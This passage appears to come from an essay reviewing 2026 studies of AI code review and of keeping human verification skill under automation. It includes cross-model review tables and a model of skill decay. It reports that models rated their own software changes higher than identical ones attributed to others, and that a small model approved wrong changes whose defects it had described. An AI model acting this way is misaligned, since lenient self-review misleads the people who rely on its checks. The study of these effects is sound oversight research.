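Even so, the proportion of changes that the company later reversed or had to fix stayed flat. This is reassuring, but twice as many changes at the same rate means about twice as many reversals and fixes. The rate also includes only errors that somebody noticed. The result is equally consistent with an automated reviewer catching what people used to catch and with AI code having fewer errors to catch. He and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't know who had found which error.

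People also write fewer comments per line of code in open-source projects for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the others. Some of the others may contain AI code that left no trace. Comments per line will also fall if changes get longer, even when reviewers spend as long as before on each one.

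### A reviewer from the same model or a different one

Controlled tests can show which reviewer repairs which errors. For *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and then either the same model or the other one reviewed it and returned a final version. The reviewer could not run the program. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the drafts and final versions were correct.

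| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own wrong drafts, which suggests that many of its errors were probably slips it wouldn't repeat. Claude repaired a few more of those drafts, but it was much better at these problems, solving 106 alone, and may have replaced the drafts with its own solutions. On Claude's ten wrong drafts, a reviewer from a different model did no better than Claude itself, and it broke 13 correct programs. The order of the models mattered more than whether they differed, and the results fit the rule that the better programmer should go last.

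*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used planted errors instead, five in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one of these reviews plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The errors found by two different models also overlapped less than those found by the same model twice. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so here too the gain could come from a better reviewer. Song also excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and could not verify the other same-model reviews.

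Planting the errors probably also makes a same-model reviewer look better than it would at work, because errors the writer would never have made don't test the reviewer's own blind spots. Neither experiment included human reviewers, and these percentages aren't comparable with the 54% at Mozilla because the errors were different.

### The four conditions and an AI teammate

A navigator needed access, knowledge, attention and a separate perspective to catch a colleague's error. An AI teammate needs the same four things but tends to lack different ones than a navigator did.

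An agent's horizon of observation is the text and images its builder gives it. This can be far more than a plotter sees, since an agent can read every log on the system. But a model can only take in a limited amount at once, and in the second X-ray session the lead agent's limit was 200,000 tokens instead of a million. The software had to condense the lead's history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Specialist agents noticed 59% of the lead's errors in that session, and 25–30% in the others. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller limit may explain the higher rate. If so, copies of a model can help each other when one has kept information that another has lost.

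Letting a reviewer run the code also gives it access to more information. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on proposed changes that looked right but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 cited either a specific input and its output or a command the reviewer had run and its result. A colleague can check this evidence without trusting the reviewer.

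Of the conditions for catching an error, knowledge is the one that copies of a model meet most easily, but they may not use what they know. For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers collected 89 programs written by AI models in which a mathematical solver had proved a security flaw. They asked the model that had written each program to review its security. The models flagged 70 of the programs, so they could usually recognize the flaws they had written. All 89 programs had flaws, so this doesn't show how often the models would have flagged a sound program.

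So agents check what they are instructed to check. The models found the flaws when asked about them, much like the ships' bearing observers, who knew more than they used. The lead agent at the beamline likewise confirmed the step size but did not check where the measurements had landed. Builders can easily fix this for errors they can name in advance, but it is harder to write an instruction for an error that nobody expects.

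A reviewer that shares the writer's training is weakest in perspective. It may also be lenient toward its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rating software changes from 0 to 10 gave their own changes higher marks than identical ones presented as another model's. A fresh session of the same model did not write the work but has the same training, and using one made little difference in Song's experiment. On a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, reviews in the writer's own session got 27.1% and reviews in a fresh one got 28.6%. The scientist at the beamline had a more distinct perspective than either kind of reviewer, because the scientist was looking at a map of a physical film while the agents were mostly looking at code and logs.

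A reviewer may not object even when all four conditions are met. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes at its high effort setting, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. The paper does not establish why, but Haiku may have judged the defects too minor to matter, as airline pilots often did with the errors they let pass.

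### Keeping people able to check

People who seldom check anything may also lose the ability to do it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this in an organization whose automatic checker sometimes stops working. The organization must decide how much human checking skill to pay for.

The model measures how well somebody can tell faulty work from sound work by a quantity called d′ (d-prime), which is zero for pure guessing. Evidence from independent sources adds up in the square of d′:

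d′² = 0.25 + K + G

The 0.25 is what people without special training can see, K is what trained skill adds, and G is what the automatic checker adds, which is zero when the checker is down. If reviewers accept false alarms on 5% of sound work, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For example, with K = 5.12 and G = 2.25, d′ is 2.76 and reviewers detect 86.8% of errors.

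Skill fades by 15% in each period unless practice and training replace it. Both cost money, and the organization picks the amounts that minimize their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan solved the problem for three checkers. The table shows what happens when each checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker's contribution G | Skill kept K | Detected while the checker works | Detected when it first fails | Detected five periods later |
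|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% |

To see why the organization with the best checker lets skill go, start from K = 0.48 and add one unit. With the weakest checker, this raises detection by about 10 percentage points while the checker works. With the best one it adds 0.2 points, because the checker already finds nearly everything. When the checker is down, the extra unit is worth about 16 points in either case, but in the example a working checker fails in the next period only 3% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, the unit adds 10.6 points next period with the weakest checker and 0.7 with the best. (The organizations in the model look further ahead than one period, but the comparison goes the same way.)

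Nobody in this example is careless. The best checker is still worth having, since an organization that uses it misses 8.8% of errors over a long run of good and bad periods, compared with 15.0% with the weakest checker. But during interruptions, the organization misses 41.3% of errors with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. If it must be able to detect half the errors at any time, it has to pay about 15% more than its cheapest plan when it uses the best checker, but meeting this requirement costs nothing extra with either of the other two.

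The numbers are invented for illustration, and the result depends on several assumptions. People's evidence has to be independent of the checker's, so that the two add up. Errors have to be equally common whether or not the checker is working, and nobody can be timing them for when it is interrupted. More evidence has to bring diminishing returns, and Gan and Gan prove that it always does in their model if reviewers accept false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound work. The organization also has to know that the checker has failed.

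The last assumption fits a service outage well, but it is a poor fit for code review by a copy of the agent that wrote the code. When both copies miss a flaw, there is no alert and the checker seems to be working. Suppose that for some share of errors the checker adds nothing and nobody knows it, so people have only their own skill to rely on. The organization with the best checker then detects 21.5% of those errors, even on an ordinary day. If that share is the same for both checkers, this organization still catches more errors overall than the one with the weakest checker until the share reaches about 19%. Below that level, the errors it misses are of the kind its users have lost the ability to see.

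There is some evidence that skill fades without practice. In a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Gan and Gan, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could account for part of the drop. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of performance on a manual approach than total experience. Neither result shows how fast a programmer who approves changes without comment would lose the ability to find bugs.

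Training people after the checker fails doesn't help with decisions they must make before the training takes effect. If skill falls by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to work, an organization that needs one unit of skill must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Accepting more false alarms works faster. In the example, if reviewers with the best checker raise their false alarm rate from 5% to 20% when it fails, they detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

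US rules for nuclear reactor operators require practice. An operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest basing such a minimum on how many errors people can find unaided, because hours on shift don't measure that. A software company could measure this by planting known bugs in a sample of code changes and having its reviewers check them with the automatic reviewer switched off.
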